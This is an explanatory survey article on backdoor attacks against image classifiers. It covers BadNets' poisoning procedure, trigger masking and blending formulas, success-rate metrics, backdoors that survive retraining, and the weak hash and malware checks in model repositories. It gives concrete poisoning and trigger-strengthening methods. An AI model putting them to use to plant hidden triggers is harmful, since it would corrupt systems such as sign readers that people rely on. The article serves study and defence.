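# Backdoor attacks on image models: BadNets, federated learning and vision transformers

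## What a backdoor in an image classifier is

In a backdoor attack, an attacker with influence over a machine-learning model's training makes the finished model behave normally on ordinary inputs but give an answer of the attacker's choosing when an input contains a particular pattern or feature. The usual example, from *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), is a program that reads street signs for a self-driving car. It identifies signs about as well as other such programs, but it mistakes a stop sign with a certain sticker on it for a speed limit sign.

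Researchers have built backdoors into models for text, audio and game play, but much of the work concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) dates the first neural-network backdoor to 2013 and the surge in research to 2017, when three groups published attacks. By 2019 the US Army Research Office and IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, had begun the TrojAI programme to develop ways to detect backdoors.

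### Training, and the check that follows it

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is the model's answer. To train the model, developers collect images, attach the correct label to each, and run an algorithm that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of error across the collection. The model can learn any regularity in the images that helps predict the labels, even one that a person would consider irrelevant.

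A model could do well on its training images by memorising them, so developers measure its accuracy on labelled images held out from training. Gu and his co-authors describe a user who pays an outside firm to train a model and accepts it only if its accuracy on these held-out images reaches an agreed threshold.

This is a good test of how the model handles images like those in the held-out set, but not of how it handles other images. If no held-out image has the sticker on it, a model with the backdoor can give the same answers as a model without it, and so get exactly the same score. Collecting more images of the same kind does not help. To expose the backdoor, the user would have to put the trigger on an image, but only the attacker knows what the trigger is. Guessing it is hopeless because even a patch of three by three pixels in ordinary 24-bit colour has about 10^65 possible patterns.

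A short proof in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) makes the argument exact. The paper is about classifiers of molecules, but nothing in the proof depends on that. Take a clean classifier and build an idealised backdoored one from it, which returns the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present and copies the clean classifier otherwise. The two can differ only on inputs that contain the trigger. If such an input really belongs to the attacker's class, the backdoored answer is correct. New errors therefore come only from inputs that contain the trigger by chance and belong to some other class:

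error of backdoored model ≤ error of clean model + Pr(trigger present by chance, and true class is not the attacker's)

If one ordinary photograph in 10,000 contains the trigger, the backdoor lowers accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Real training may not find weights that match the idealised classifier, so the proof shows only that a backdoor need not lower accuracy. In practice the loss is often tiny. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, to train a classifier to label any image containing a nine-pixel pattern as "hen". Accuracy on ordinary images was 69.1% both before and after the attack, and the backdoor worked on 99% of images with the pattern.

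### Backdoor, trigger and target class

A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when an input contains a particular pattern, object or feature, called the trigger. The target class is the label the attacker wants the model to give to inputs with the trigger.

The formal definition in *BadNets* is a little wider than this. It starts from a function that returns 1 for an input with the trigger and 0 for any other. The attacker wants a model that meets the user's accuracy threshold but, whenever the function returns 1, gives a different label from the one an honestly trained model would give. The wrong label may vary from image to image, or the attacker may not care which one it is. Most later work considers only backdoors that send every image with the trigger to one target class. In class-specific backdoors, the trigger works only on images from certain classes,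 but Gao and colleagues note that most attacks and defences ignore this type.

Gu and colleagues explain how a model can hold two behaviours at once by imagining two networks side by side. One classifies the image and the other checks only for the trigger. A last layer outputs the first network's answer unless the second has detected the trigger. An attacker usually cannot deliver this combined network, because the user has specified the architecture and would notice extra parts. The attacker has to find weights for the user's own architecture that do both jobs, and training on poisoned data is a simple way to find them.

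For a trigger that consists of pixels, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, give the standard formula for placing it:

P(x) = x(1 − m) + Δm

Here x is the original image, written as a grid of pixel values, and P(x) is the image with the trigger. Δ (delta) is a grid of the same size that holds the trigger pattern, and the mask m, also the same size, determines where the pattern goes. The multiplication is done pixel by pixel. Where m is 0, the original pixel stays, and where m is 1, the pattern's pixel replaces it. To put a white three-by-three-pixel square in the corner of a 32-by-32 image, the attacker uses a mask with nine ones and 1,015 zeros, and a Δ that is white at those nine places. Values of m between 0 and 1 blend the two, so setting m to 0.2 everywhere keeps 80% of each original pixel under a faint overlay.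 The formula does not cover triggers such as a purple car, which is not produced by masking, or a slight warp of the whole image, which moves pixels instead of replacing them.

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples. They apply the formula to some training images, so that the model learns the association, and later to the image they want the model to misclassify. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has added or altered. If 500 images in a set of 50,000 are poisoned, the rate is 1%.

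### Measuring an attack

Two numbers measure how well a backdoor attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images with the trigger that the model gives the attacker's chosen label. An attacker wants a high ASR and a clean accuracy close to that of a model without a backdoor.

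Papers differ in which images they count when calculating the attack success rate (ASR), so their figures may not be directly comparable. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) excludes images that already belong to the target class. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define the rate over the whole test set.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images in ten equal classes, and the attack has failed completely, so the trigger has no effect on the model. The model classifies 95% of the images in each class correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes. The experimenter stamps the trigger on all the images.

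- With the target class left out, 9,000 images remain. The model misclassifies 450 of them, and a ninth of those, 50 images, land in the target class by accident. The ASR is 50 out of 9,000, or 0.6%.
- With the target class counted, the same 50 images join the 950 target-class images that the model classifies correctly. The ASR is 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%.

So a paper that counts every test image reports a success rate of about 10% for an attack that did nothing. The gap between the two rules shrinks as attacks improve. If the trigger moves half of the images from other classes into the target class, and target-class images keep their label, the success rate is 50% when target-class images are excluded and 55% when they are counted. At full success, both rules give 100%. The gap also shrinks as the number of classes grows. It is at most 50 percentage points with two equal classes and 0.1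 percentage points with 1,000.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also ran each triggered test on a model without the backdoor, and its scores varied widely by task. On ImageNet it scored 0%. On a task of reading two-digit numbers, where the backdoor was meant to make the model add the digits, it scored about 10%, because each number from 00 to 09 equals the sum of its digits. In a text experiment, where the backdoor was meant to make the model label every film review containing a certain name as positive, the clean model scored 53%, so the backdoored model's 98% is a gain of 45 points.

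The remedy is to publish the clean model's figure next to the ASR. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) reports this figure as "ASR-Baseline". Without it, or at least a statement of which images were counted, a low ASR is hard to interpret or compare with a low ASR from another paper.

### Who the attacker may be

What an attacker can do depends on which stage of making the model they have access to. The table combines the assumptions that Gu and colleagues make about outside trainers and publishers, Doan and colleagues about data suppliers, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov about code authors. The row on federated learning, in which many participants train locally and a server combines their model updates, follows *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018).

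| Attacker | Controls | Does not control, or cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourced trainer | Training data, training settings, the weights that go back to the user | The architecture; the user's held-out images |
| Supplier of training data | The images supplied, and often their labels | The architecture, the training settings, the system that later runs the model |
| Publisher of a pre-trained model | The whole of the original training | The user's further training on new images with new classes |
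| Participant in federated learning | Local data, local training, the update that goes to the server | The server's way of combining updates; the honest participants |
| Author of training code | The part of the code that computes the loss | The training images, the training settings, the finished model |

The outsourced trainer has the easiest job, and Gao and colleagues report that such attacks usually come close to an ASR of 100%. The publisher of a pre-trained model cannot name a target class without knowing which classes the user will retrain it on. For example, a user might download a model of American street signs and retrain it on Swedish ones. Gu and colleagues therefore aim only to make the retrained model produce errors when the trigger is present. The federated participant has complete control over a very small part of the training, and can corrupt the submitted update itself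 as well as the data behind it. Corrupting the update is called model poisoning. The author of code knows the least of these attackers, but Gao and colleagues point out that one compromised library could reach the most victims. They also list an attacker who, after training, flips bits of the weights in the memory of the machine that runs the model.

Most of these people still have to get the trigger into an input once the model is in use. But Bagdasaryan, Veit and their co-authors described semantic triggers, features such as a car's colour that occur in the scene itself, so no one has to edit the image. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, later wrote in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data, which is true of pixel patterns but too strong as a general statement.

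### What a backdoor is not

Poisoning does not always produce a backdoor. In the older, untargeted kind, the attacker wants to reduce the model's overall accuracy, and Gao and colleagues compare the result to a denial-of-service attack. Accuracy on held-out images drops, which reveals the attack. Held-out images can also reveal some targeted attacks that have no trigger. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack by Shen and co-authors on jointly trained models, in which poisoning 10% of the training data led the model to misclassify one class 99% of the time. Anyone who checked the model's results on held-out images of that class would notice the errors.

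To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes a classifier that nobody has tampered with and computes a change to the input, often too small for a person to see, that makes the classifier assign the image to another class. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in non-malicious software, whereas a backdoor is there because someone put it in the model.

A third related problem involves no attacker. Suppose every photograph of a ship in a training set came from one agency and has the agency's logo in the corner. A classifier may learn to recognise the logo instead of the ship, and will then label a picture of a cow with the logo as a ship. This is very close to how a backdoor works, because the model relies on a small feature that predicted the label during training, but nobody chose the logo as a trigger or kept it secret. NIST therefore leaves flaws that cause failures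 without an adversary out of its taxonomy. The distinction is less clear to someone inspecting a finished model, because the weights don't show whether anyone intended the model to learn the feature.

### Are pixel-pattern backdoors weaker than adversarial examples?

Bagdasaryan and colleagues claimed in 2018 that pixel-pattern backdoors are "strictly weaker" than adversarial examples. The backdoor attacker has to corrupt the training and then alter the input, while an adversarial example causes the same mistake in an uncorrupted model through changes to the input alone. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov repeated the point in 2020 and complained that most of the backdoor literature doesn't acknowledge it.

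The argument needs three premises. A pixel-pattern backdoor takes two interventions by definition. The 2018 paper exempts semantic triggers for this reason, and uses the claim mainly to argue for studying semantic triggers.

An adversarial example takes only one intervention, but computing it requires the model's weights, many queries to the model, or a similar model to practise on. An attacker who supplies poisoned images needs none of these and can choose a trigger before the model exists. One attack is strictly weaker than another only if it demands everything the other does and more, so this attacker's backdoor is not strictly weaker than an adversarial example. It is strictly weaker when the attacker is an outsourced trainer, who already holds the weights.

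The most obvious reply to the last premise, that both attacks achieve the same result, is that attackers usually compute an adversarial example for one particular image, while a single trigger works on any image. An attacker can put the same sticker on any stop sign without running a new optimisation.

But reuse on any image does not separate backdoors from adversarial attacks, because some adversarial attacks also work on any image. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) looked for one patch that would make unmodified ImageNet classifiers report a chosen class wherever it appeared. They pasted a patch into many different images at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted it to raise the average log-probability of the chosen class. One classifier identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence, but reported a toaster with 99% confidence once the printed patch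 lay next to the banana. A patch fitted to four classifiers also worked on a fifth that the researchers could not access during the fitting, which weakens the point about knowledge too. The definition in *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out* (2020) inserts such a patch into the image with the same masking formula as a trigger. Gao and colleagues call it a "ghost" backdoor, one that is present in a clean model.

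Backdoor triggers "can be much *smaller*" than adversarial patches, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov concede. Brown and colleagues say that their adversarial patch has to be much larger than the change that fools a classifier on one image, and when they tried it on another company's phone app, it had an effect only if it filled a significant part of the picture. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained an ImageNet model to respond to a single pixel. The backdoor succeeded 99% of the time and reduced accuracy by 0.2 points. Their attacker controlled the training code, but Doan and colleagues (2022) used a single-pixel trigger on smaller datasets by poisoning less than 10% of the data, and report results similar to those for an ordinary patch.

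The attacker also chooses what the trigger looks like. Optimisation determines the look of an adversarial patch, although Brown and colleagues disguised theirs as a tie-dyed peace sign without losing much of its effect. A trigger can be a plain sticky note, which means nothing to anyone who does not know about the backdoor.

Making a model robust to small adversarial changes would also stop backdoors with small triggers. If no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer, a trigger smaller than that size cannot alter it either. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses this step to argue that such robustness is incompatible with so small a trigger. Large triggers would still work, and Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to outlast any cure for adversarial examples, because a classifier is meant to recognise particular properties of an image and act on them. But large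 adversarial patches also survive protection against small changes, so this argument counts only if someone develops a defence that stops patches but not triggers.

An attacker who has the model's weights, can edit the input and does not mind a conspicuous patch probably gains little by poisoning the model, so the claim is right about this attacker. But "strictly" is too strong, because a backdoor offers something no known universal patch does to an attacker who can only supply data, or who needs the trigger to be one pixel or an ordinary sticky note.

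## BadNets: poisoned labels and a visible trigger

Since the user fixes the architecture, the weights alone must hold both the classifier and the trigger detector. Gu and colleagues tested whether an ordinary network can hold both, using handwritten digits, American traffic signs, and a traffic-sign network that a new owner retrains for Swedish signs. They call a network with this kind of backdoor a BadNet.

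### The poisoning procedure

The attacker lets ordinary training find the weights, and only changes the data:

1. Pick a random share p of the training images and copy them.
2. Put the trigger on every copy.
3. Give each copy the label the attacker wants.
4. Add the copies to the original images and train the network on all of them.

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. With p = 0.1, the attacker adds 6,000 copies, so the poisoning rate is 6,000 out of 66,000, or 9.1%. In general the rate is p/(1 + p), so an attacker who copies every image reaches only 50%. Gu and colleagues plot results for training sets with 10%, 33% and 50% triggered images, which would match p = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 if they rounded 9.1% up to 10%.

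The originals stay in the set with their correct labels, and this forces the network to learn the trigger. Write F for the network, L for the loss on one image, P(x) for the image x with the trigger, y for its true label and t for the attacker's label. Training now minimises

Σ L(F(x), y) over all originals + Σ L(F(P(x)), t) over the copies

Each copied image is in the training set twice, with different labels, and the two versions differ only in the trigger. A network that ignores the trigger must get one of them wrong. To make both sums small, the network must detect the trigger and change its answer when the trigger is present, so training produces a trigger detector without anyone designing it.

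In some of the digit attacks this was not quite enough, and Gu and his co-authors had to change the step size, or the number of images processed at each step, before the training error settled. An outsourced trainer can make these changes, unlike someone who only supplies images.

### Handwritten digits

The first test used a small convolutional network (CNN), an image model that applies small learned filters across the image. It had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Trained without poisoned data, it classified 99.5% of digits correctly.

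BadNets used two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same corner. The researchers checked that this corner is dark in all the clean images, so neither trigger occurs by chance. The bound in the previous section implies that a backdoor with such a trigger need not reduce accuracy.

In the single-target attack, the attacker wants the network to classify one digit as another when the trigger is present, for example a 1 as a 5. Gu and colleagues trained a BadNet with the single-pixel trigger for each of the 90 possible pairs. They count errors against the attacker's labels, so a low error rate on triggered images means that the attack worked. The highest was 0.09%, for 1 classified as 5, which is a single image out of the 1,135 ones in MNIST's test set. On clean images, the BadNets had error rates between 0.45% and 0.67%, compared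 with 0.5% for the network trained only on clean data.

In the all-to-all attack, the trigger should make the network output the next digit up, so a 3 becomes a 4 and a 4 becomes a 5. This is harder than outputting one fixed digit whenever the trigger appears, because the network still has to recognise the digit before shifting it. The average error was 0.56% on triggered images and 0.48% on clean images, slightly below the 0.50% for a network trained without poisoned images. The backdoored network's two error rates are understandably close, because a digit it misreads will usually still be wrong after the shift.

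In later papers, "BadNets" usually means a simpler attack than either of these. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) and *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) both describe it as stamping a visible trigger on some of the training images and giving all of those images the same target label.

Gu and colleagues also varied the proportion of triggered images in the training set. As it increased, the error on triggered images fell and the error on clean images rose. The attack still succeeded at 10%, the lowest proportion they plotted, so the experiment does not show how few triggered images are enough.

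### Traffic signs and a Post-it note

Gu and colleagues also tested a traffic sign detector, a more realistic case than a digit reader because its failures could harm people. They used Faster R-CNN, which finds objects in a photograph and then classifies them. One CNN extracts features from the image, a second part proposes rectangles that may contain a sign, and fully connected layers decide what kind of sign, if any, each rectangle holds. The training data were 8,612 images of American traffic signs, with a rectangle marked around every sign. The researchers sorted the signs into three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings.

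BadNets used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. It positioned and scaled these stickers using the bounding boxes in the data, which don't record the sign's angle, so the pasted stickers don't tilt with the signs. For each sticker, it trained one network to classify stop signs with that sticker as speed-limit signs.

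| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, all signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs only | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | not given | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

The last row has no figure for the honest network, but a second experiment gives an upper limit. In that experiment, an honest network still recognised 81.3% of stop signs with a yellow square on them, so the sticker alone can cause at most 18.7% of signs to be misread, compared with 90.3% with the backdoor.

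The paper's introduction puts the loss of clean accuracy at less than 1%. This is right for the yellow square and the flower, but the bomb network lost 2.9 points. Accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell with all three stickers, and by 12 points with the bomb. The overall averages hide this because they weight each class by its number of signs, and speed-limit signs made up only about 22% of the test set, a share inferred from those averages. A user who checks only whether overall accuracy passes a threshold would probably accept the bomb network, but one who could compare it with an honest model class by class would have reason to be suspicious.

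For each sticker, BadNets also trains a network to give triggered signs a random wrong label, and reports the results for the yellow square. This network's accuracy on triggered signs was 1.3%, compared with 82.0% for an honest network on the same signs. Guessing among the three classes without using the sign would be right a third of the time, so the backdoored network has to recognise the sign and then avoid the correct answer. Its clean accuracy was 86.4%, which the paper calls only marginally lower than the honest network's 90.0%.

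The researchers also stuck an ordinary yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The BadNet labelled the picture a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The network had trained only on stickers pasted in by software, so the result shows that a backdoor learned this way can respond to a real piece of paper. But the test used one photograph, and 95% is the network's confidence in that one answer, so it doesn't show how often the note would work from other distances or in other light.

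### Where the trigger detector is

A filter in a convolutional layer is a small grid of weights, five by five in the digit network, that slides over the image. At each position, it multiplies each pixel by the weight above it and adds up the results. A filter with one large positive weight surrounded by negative weights gives a high output for an isolated bright dot and a low output for a broad pen stroke. Gu and colleagues plotted the first-layer filters of two all-to-all digit BadNets, one for each trigger, and found that both had some filters that seemed to detect only the trigger.

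BadNets found no filters dedicated to detecting the sticker in the traffic-sign networks. The paper suggests this is partly because signs, and the stickers on them, appear in many sizes and at many angles, so no single small filter can detect them all. In a CNN, the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into shapes. The network may build its sticker detector across layers in the same way.

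Gu and colleagues then examined the last convolutional layer. They averaged each neuron's activation over clean images and over triggered images, and compared the two by subtraction. Three groups of neurons stood out. They describe these neurons as active if and only if the trigger is present, and the others as unaffected by it. Averages can't support a claim that strong, because they don't show whether a neuron responds to every triggered image or strongly to some of them. Still, the trained weights contained something like the separate detector that the attacker was not allowed to add. The finding led to fine-pruning, a defence that removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, and to the next attack.

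### Retraining on Swedish signs

Most people who need a large image model download one that somebody else has trained and adapt it to their own task, which is called transfer learning. In the third case study, the user downloads the BadNet trained on American signs and adapts it to sort Swedish signs into five classes. Following common advice of the time, the user keeps the convolutional layers unchanged ("frozen"), because they extract features useful for any sign, and trains the fully connected layers from scratch. The attacker has no part in this retraining, and none of the Swedish training images has a sticker or a wrong label.

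The attacker cannot pick a target class, so Gu and colleagues measured success by how far accuracy fell when the sticker was present. To strengthen the attack, they also multiplied the weights leading into the three groups of trigger neurons by a factor k before publishing the American network.

| Network, after retraining on Swedish signs | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
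| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| BadNet, unmodified | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| BadNet, k = 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 |
| BadNet, k = 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| BadNet, k = 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 |
| BadNet, k = 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 |

The abstract reports that the backdoor survives retraining and causes an average drop in accuracy of 25%. That figure comes from the network strengthened with k = 20, which classifies 45.1% of triggered signs correctly, 25.1 points below the honest network's 70.2%. The unstrengthened BadNet classifies 61.6% correctly, only 8.6 points below the honest network.

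The 8.6-point difference may be due to chance, since Gu and colleagues report no repeated training runs and two networks can differ widely by chance. On clean "mandatory" signs, the BadNet beat the honest network by 13.7 points for reasons unrelated to the trigger. Comparing the BadNet's accuracy with and without the sticker gives more convincing evidence. Adding the sticker lowered its accuracy by 13.3 points on average, with drops in all five classes, while the honest network lost 2.5 points. The trigger neurons also still responded to the sticker on Swedish signs. The backdoor therefore survived, but in a much weaker form than the abstract suggests.

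The paper also misstates how much clean accuracy the stronger attack loses. It reports a 3% loss at k = 20, but the accuracy there, 68.3%, is 4.4 points below the honest network and 6.6 below the unmodified BadNet. The only 3-point gaps are between k = 20 and its neighbours, k = 10 and k = 30, and neither is a sensible baseline. Compared with the honest network, the k = 20 attack lowers accuracy by 4.4 points on clean signs and 25.1 points on triggered signs.

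BadNets does not explain why the retrained network makes mistakes when it receives a signal it has never seen, but one possible explanation lies in how training works. The algorithm changes a connection in proportion to the activity of the neuron that feeds it. If a trigger neuron is inactive on clean Swedish signs, its connections to the new layers stay close to their random starting values. When a sticker appears, the neuron sends a signal through these untrained connections and shifts the output in an arbitrary direction. Multiplying the weights by k makes this shift about k times larger. If the neuron is slightly active on ordinary signs, k amplifies that activity too, which would explain why clean accuracy also falls.

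### Frozen layers and full retraining

The Swedish attack has two weaknesses. The attacker cannot choose the wrong answer, and the user has to leave the convolutional layers alone.

In 2019, Yao and colleagues described "latent" backdoors, which take effect only after another party retrains the model. In their example, an attacker publishes a model that recognises celebrities, and a company later retrains it to recognise its staff. The attacker wants the retrained model to identify anyone with the trigger as one particular employee. Because the published model has no label for that employee, the attacker collects pictures of the employee and trains an internal layer to respond to the trigger as it responds to that person's face. When the company adds the employee as a class, its own training connects those features to the employee's name. Testing every label of the published model would not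 reveal the backdoor, because the target isn't among them. Yao and colleagues tested the attack on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises.

*BadEncoder* (2021) applied the idea to image encoders. These models learn from unlabelled pictures to turn an image into a list of features, which other people use to build classifiers. A single poisoned encoder passed its backdoor to classifiers for several tasks. The experiments included two real encoders, from Google and OpenAI.

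The second weakness was harder to remove. Of the four defences that Yao and colleagues tried, only retraining several layers instead of just the last one disrupted their attack, and this sometimes reduced accuracy. Sha and colleagues retrained whole networks on clean data. With a poisoned encoder from the *BadEncoder* attack, the ASR fell from 99.8% to 12.7% after a single pass through the training images. A BadNets-style backdoor was more persistent. In a test of transfer learning with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its ASR fell from 94.5% to 22.1% after 100 passes. When Sha and colleagues varied the step size between large and small values, three passes reduced it to 9.6%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. They argue that large steps remove the network's response to the trigger, while small ones preserve its performance on ordinary images. With ten classes, an attack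 that had no effect would have an ASR of about 10% if images already in the target class were counted.

The Swedish result therefore seems to have depended on the frozen layers. A user who had retrained every layer might have erased most of the backdoor without knowing it was there. But freezing layers was normal practice. Yao and colleagues cite tutorials from Google and Facebook that recommended retraining only the last layer, and note that whoever publishes a model can also recommend which layers to freeze.

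Retraining the whole model no longer reliably removes a backdoor. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) confirm that earlier attacks of this type often drop to an ASR of 1 to 3% when the user retrains the whole model for a different kind of image, but they present a backdoor that survives. In one test, the attacker prepared a model with one collection of overhead photographs and the user retrained all of it on another. The trigger then made the model label 87% of images from other classes as "parking lot", compared with 18% for the best earlier targeted attack. The attacker has to guess the user's task well enough to collect similar images and must know what the target class looks like. Jin and colleagues do not claim that the attack carries over to unrelated tasks.

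A backdoor can also survive distillation, in which a new "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor that passes to the student even when every image in the process is clean.

### What model repositories check

A poisoned model can do harm only if it reaches users, so Gu and colleagues examined how people obtained models in 2017. A popular source was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page with links to 39 models for a program called Caffe. A typical entry led to a short text file with a download address and a hash, which is a fingerprint computed from the model file. If the file changes, so does the hash, so users can compute the hash of their download and compare it with the listed one to check that they have the file the entry describes.

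The simplest way for an attacker to distribute a poisoned model was to edit the wiki, either adding the model or redirecting an existing link to it. The attacker could compute the new entry's hash from the poisoned file, so the hash would be valid. An attacker could also swap the file itself by breaking into the server that stored it or intercepting an unencrypted download. The hash would then be wrong, but users would notice only if they checked it.

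People who downloaded shared Caffe models apparently did not check the files against their listed hashes. The hash listed for one well-known model, Network in Network, didn't match the file. By the time of the 2019 journal version of the paper, 63 people had starred the entry and none of its 25 comments mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspect that the model's author had simply updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. Of the 27 models' text files, 20 listed no hash at all. Caffe had a download script that checked hashes, but it failed on 22 of the 27 models, so most people probably downloaded them by hand.

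Keras, another widely used program, stored a hash for each of its models and had code to compare it with the download, but a bug prevented the comparison. When the researchers replaced a hash with zeros, Keras still loaded the model. They reported the bug and called on repositories to let authors sign their models digitally, as software distributors already did. A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. This makes it a good defence against tampered downloads, but not against a signer who poisoned the model.

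Model repositories have grown greatly since then, and the largest, Hugging Face, now hosts more than two million models. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared the security of five repositories. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, leaked passwords and keys, and suspicious content in pickle files, a Python format that can run code on the user's computer when opened. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog also scan its models. The other four repositories (Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub) document no such scanning, and PyTorch Hub downloads and runs code directly from public repositories.

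Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time someone commits a change, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. The scanner is Cisco's ClamAV, and in Cisco's announcement of their partnership, Hugging Face promises "comprehensive protection" against both ordinary malware and threats unique to AI models. The documentation also covers signing changes with GPG, a digital signature tool, which is part of what Gu and colleagues had asked for.

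A network with a backdoor like those in *BadNets* has the same architecture as a clean network and contains no code of its own. Only the values of its weights differ, so a scanner that looks for malicious code can't detect the backdoor. The usual advice to share models as plain weights, which Digregorio and colleagues consider relatively safe against hidden code, doesn't help here because the backdoor is in the weights.

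Most known cases of malicious models involve harmful code rather than backdoors learned from poisoned data. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes four pieces of real malware in shared models, which its authors reported to Hugging Face. Protect AI's database has a "backdoor" category, but according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), it covers hidden changes to a model's architecture, which a BadNet doesn't have.

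Nguyen and his co-authors also studied how people use models after a scanner has flagged them. They took the 16,977 Hugging Face models that the database had flagged by January 2026 and searched public code on GitHub for their names. A flag can mean only that the file format is unsafe, so this is not a count of attacks. They found 3,757 of the models in more than 5,000 software projects, and users had built 419 further models on top of flagged ones. The researchers also analysed 1,156 Python files that load such models, and found no code that checked where the model came from in any of the recurring patterns.

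## What can serve as a trigger

The triggers in *BadNets* were small, visible and much the same on every image, and the poisoned images carried false labels. Later attacks dropped each of these features, sometimes several at once. Triggers differ in five main ways:

- The trigger may occupy a small area or spread over the whole image.
- It may be obvious, faint or impossible to see.
- It may be the same on every image or different on each one.
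- Software may add it to the picture, or it may be in the scene when the camera takes the photograph.
- The poisoned training images may carry false labels or correct ones.

Surveys usually sort triggers into types instead. Abbasi and colleagues use four: patches, blended patterns, semantic features and image transformations. Each type mixes several of the properties above, so the types overlap. For example, glasses appear in the survey as both a patch and a semantic trigger.

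The trigger can also look different in the training images than in the images used after deployment. People may inspect a training set, but often nobody looks at the images a deployed system receives, so an attacker may want a faint trigger for training and a strong one for deployment.

| Trigger | Area | In the poisoned images | In use | Same on every image? | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker (*BadNets*) | Small | Visible | Visible; software or a real sticker | Yes | False |
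| Blended picture | Whole image | Faint | Stronger; software | Yes | False |
| Glasses | Small | Faint or visible | Visible; software or real glasses | Yes | False |
| Corner pattern on hard images | Small | Faint or visible | Faint or visible; software | Yes | Correct |
| Sine wave | Whole image | Nearly invisible | As faint or stronger; software | Yes | Correct |
| Hidden patch | Small | Absent | Visible; software | Yes, but the position varies | Correct |
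| Reflection | Large | Looks natural | Looks natural; software | No | Correct |
| Warp | Whole image | Hard to see | Hard to see; software | Yes | False |
| Hidden bit string | Whole image | Invisible | Invisible; software | No | Usually false |
| Car colour | One object | Visible | Visible; already in the scene | Yes | False |

The visible patch with false labels is still the standard attack for comparison, and Abbasi and colleagues call it canonical. Most of the work they survey concerns image classification, where datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet make results easy to reproduce. They list the lack of common benchmarks across other tasks as a gap.

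### Blended triggers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, gave the attacker much less power than *BadNets* did. Their attacker can only add a few mislabelled images to the training data, and knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. They attacked a face recognition network that had to distinguish 1,283 people in around 600,000 video frames. Without poisoning, the network identified 97.8% of test images correctly.

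To blend a pattern k into an image x, the attacker takes a weighted average of the two:

αk + (1 − α)x

This is the masking formula with every entry of the mask set to α. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise as patterns. With 115 poisoned images and the noise at α = 0.2, which is hard to see in a photograph, they got an ASR of 54% when the pattern was equally faint at test time and 97% when they raised α to 0.5. The cartoon is easier to notice at the same strength, but the model could learn it from a much fainter copy. With α = 0.02 in training and 0.2 at test time, 115 poisoned images gave an ASR of 83% and 577 gave 99.9%.

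The poisoning rate of 115 in 600,000, or about 0.02%, understates the scale of the attack. The average person in the set had fewer than 470 photographs, so the 115 false ones made up about a fifth of the images under the target person's name. Training also drew the same number of images for every name, regardless of how many photographs each had.

Another attack in the same paper needs even less poisoned data and uses a whole photograph as the trigger. The attacker makes five copies of one face with slight noise and labels them with another person's name. In each of ten runs, the trained model gave that name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. This probably shows little more than the network memorising a picture, since the backdoor works only on near copies of it.

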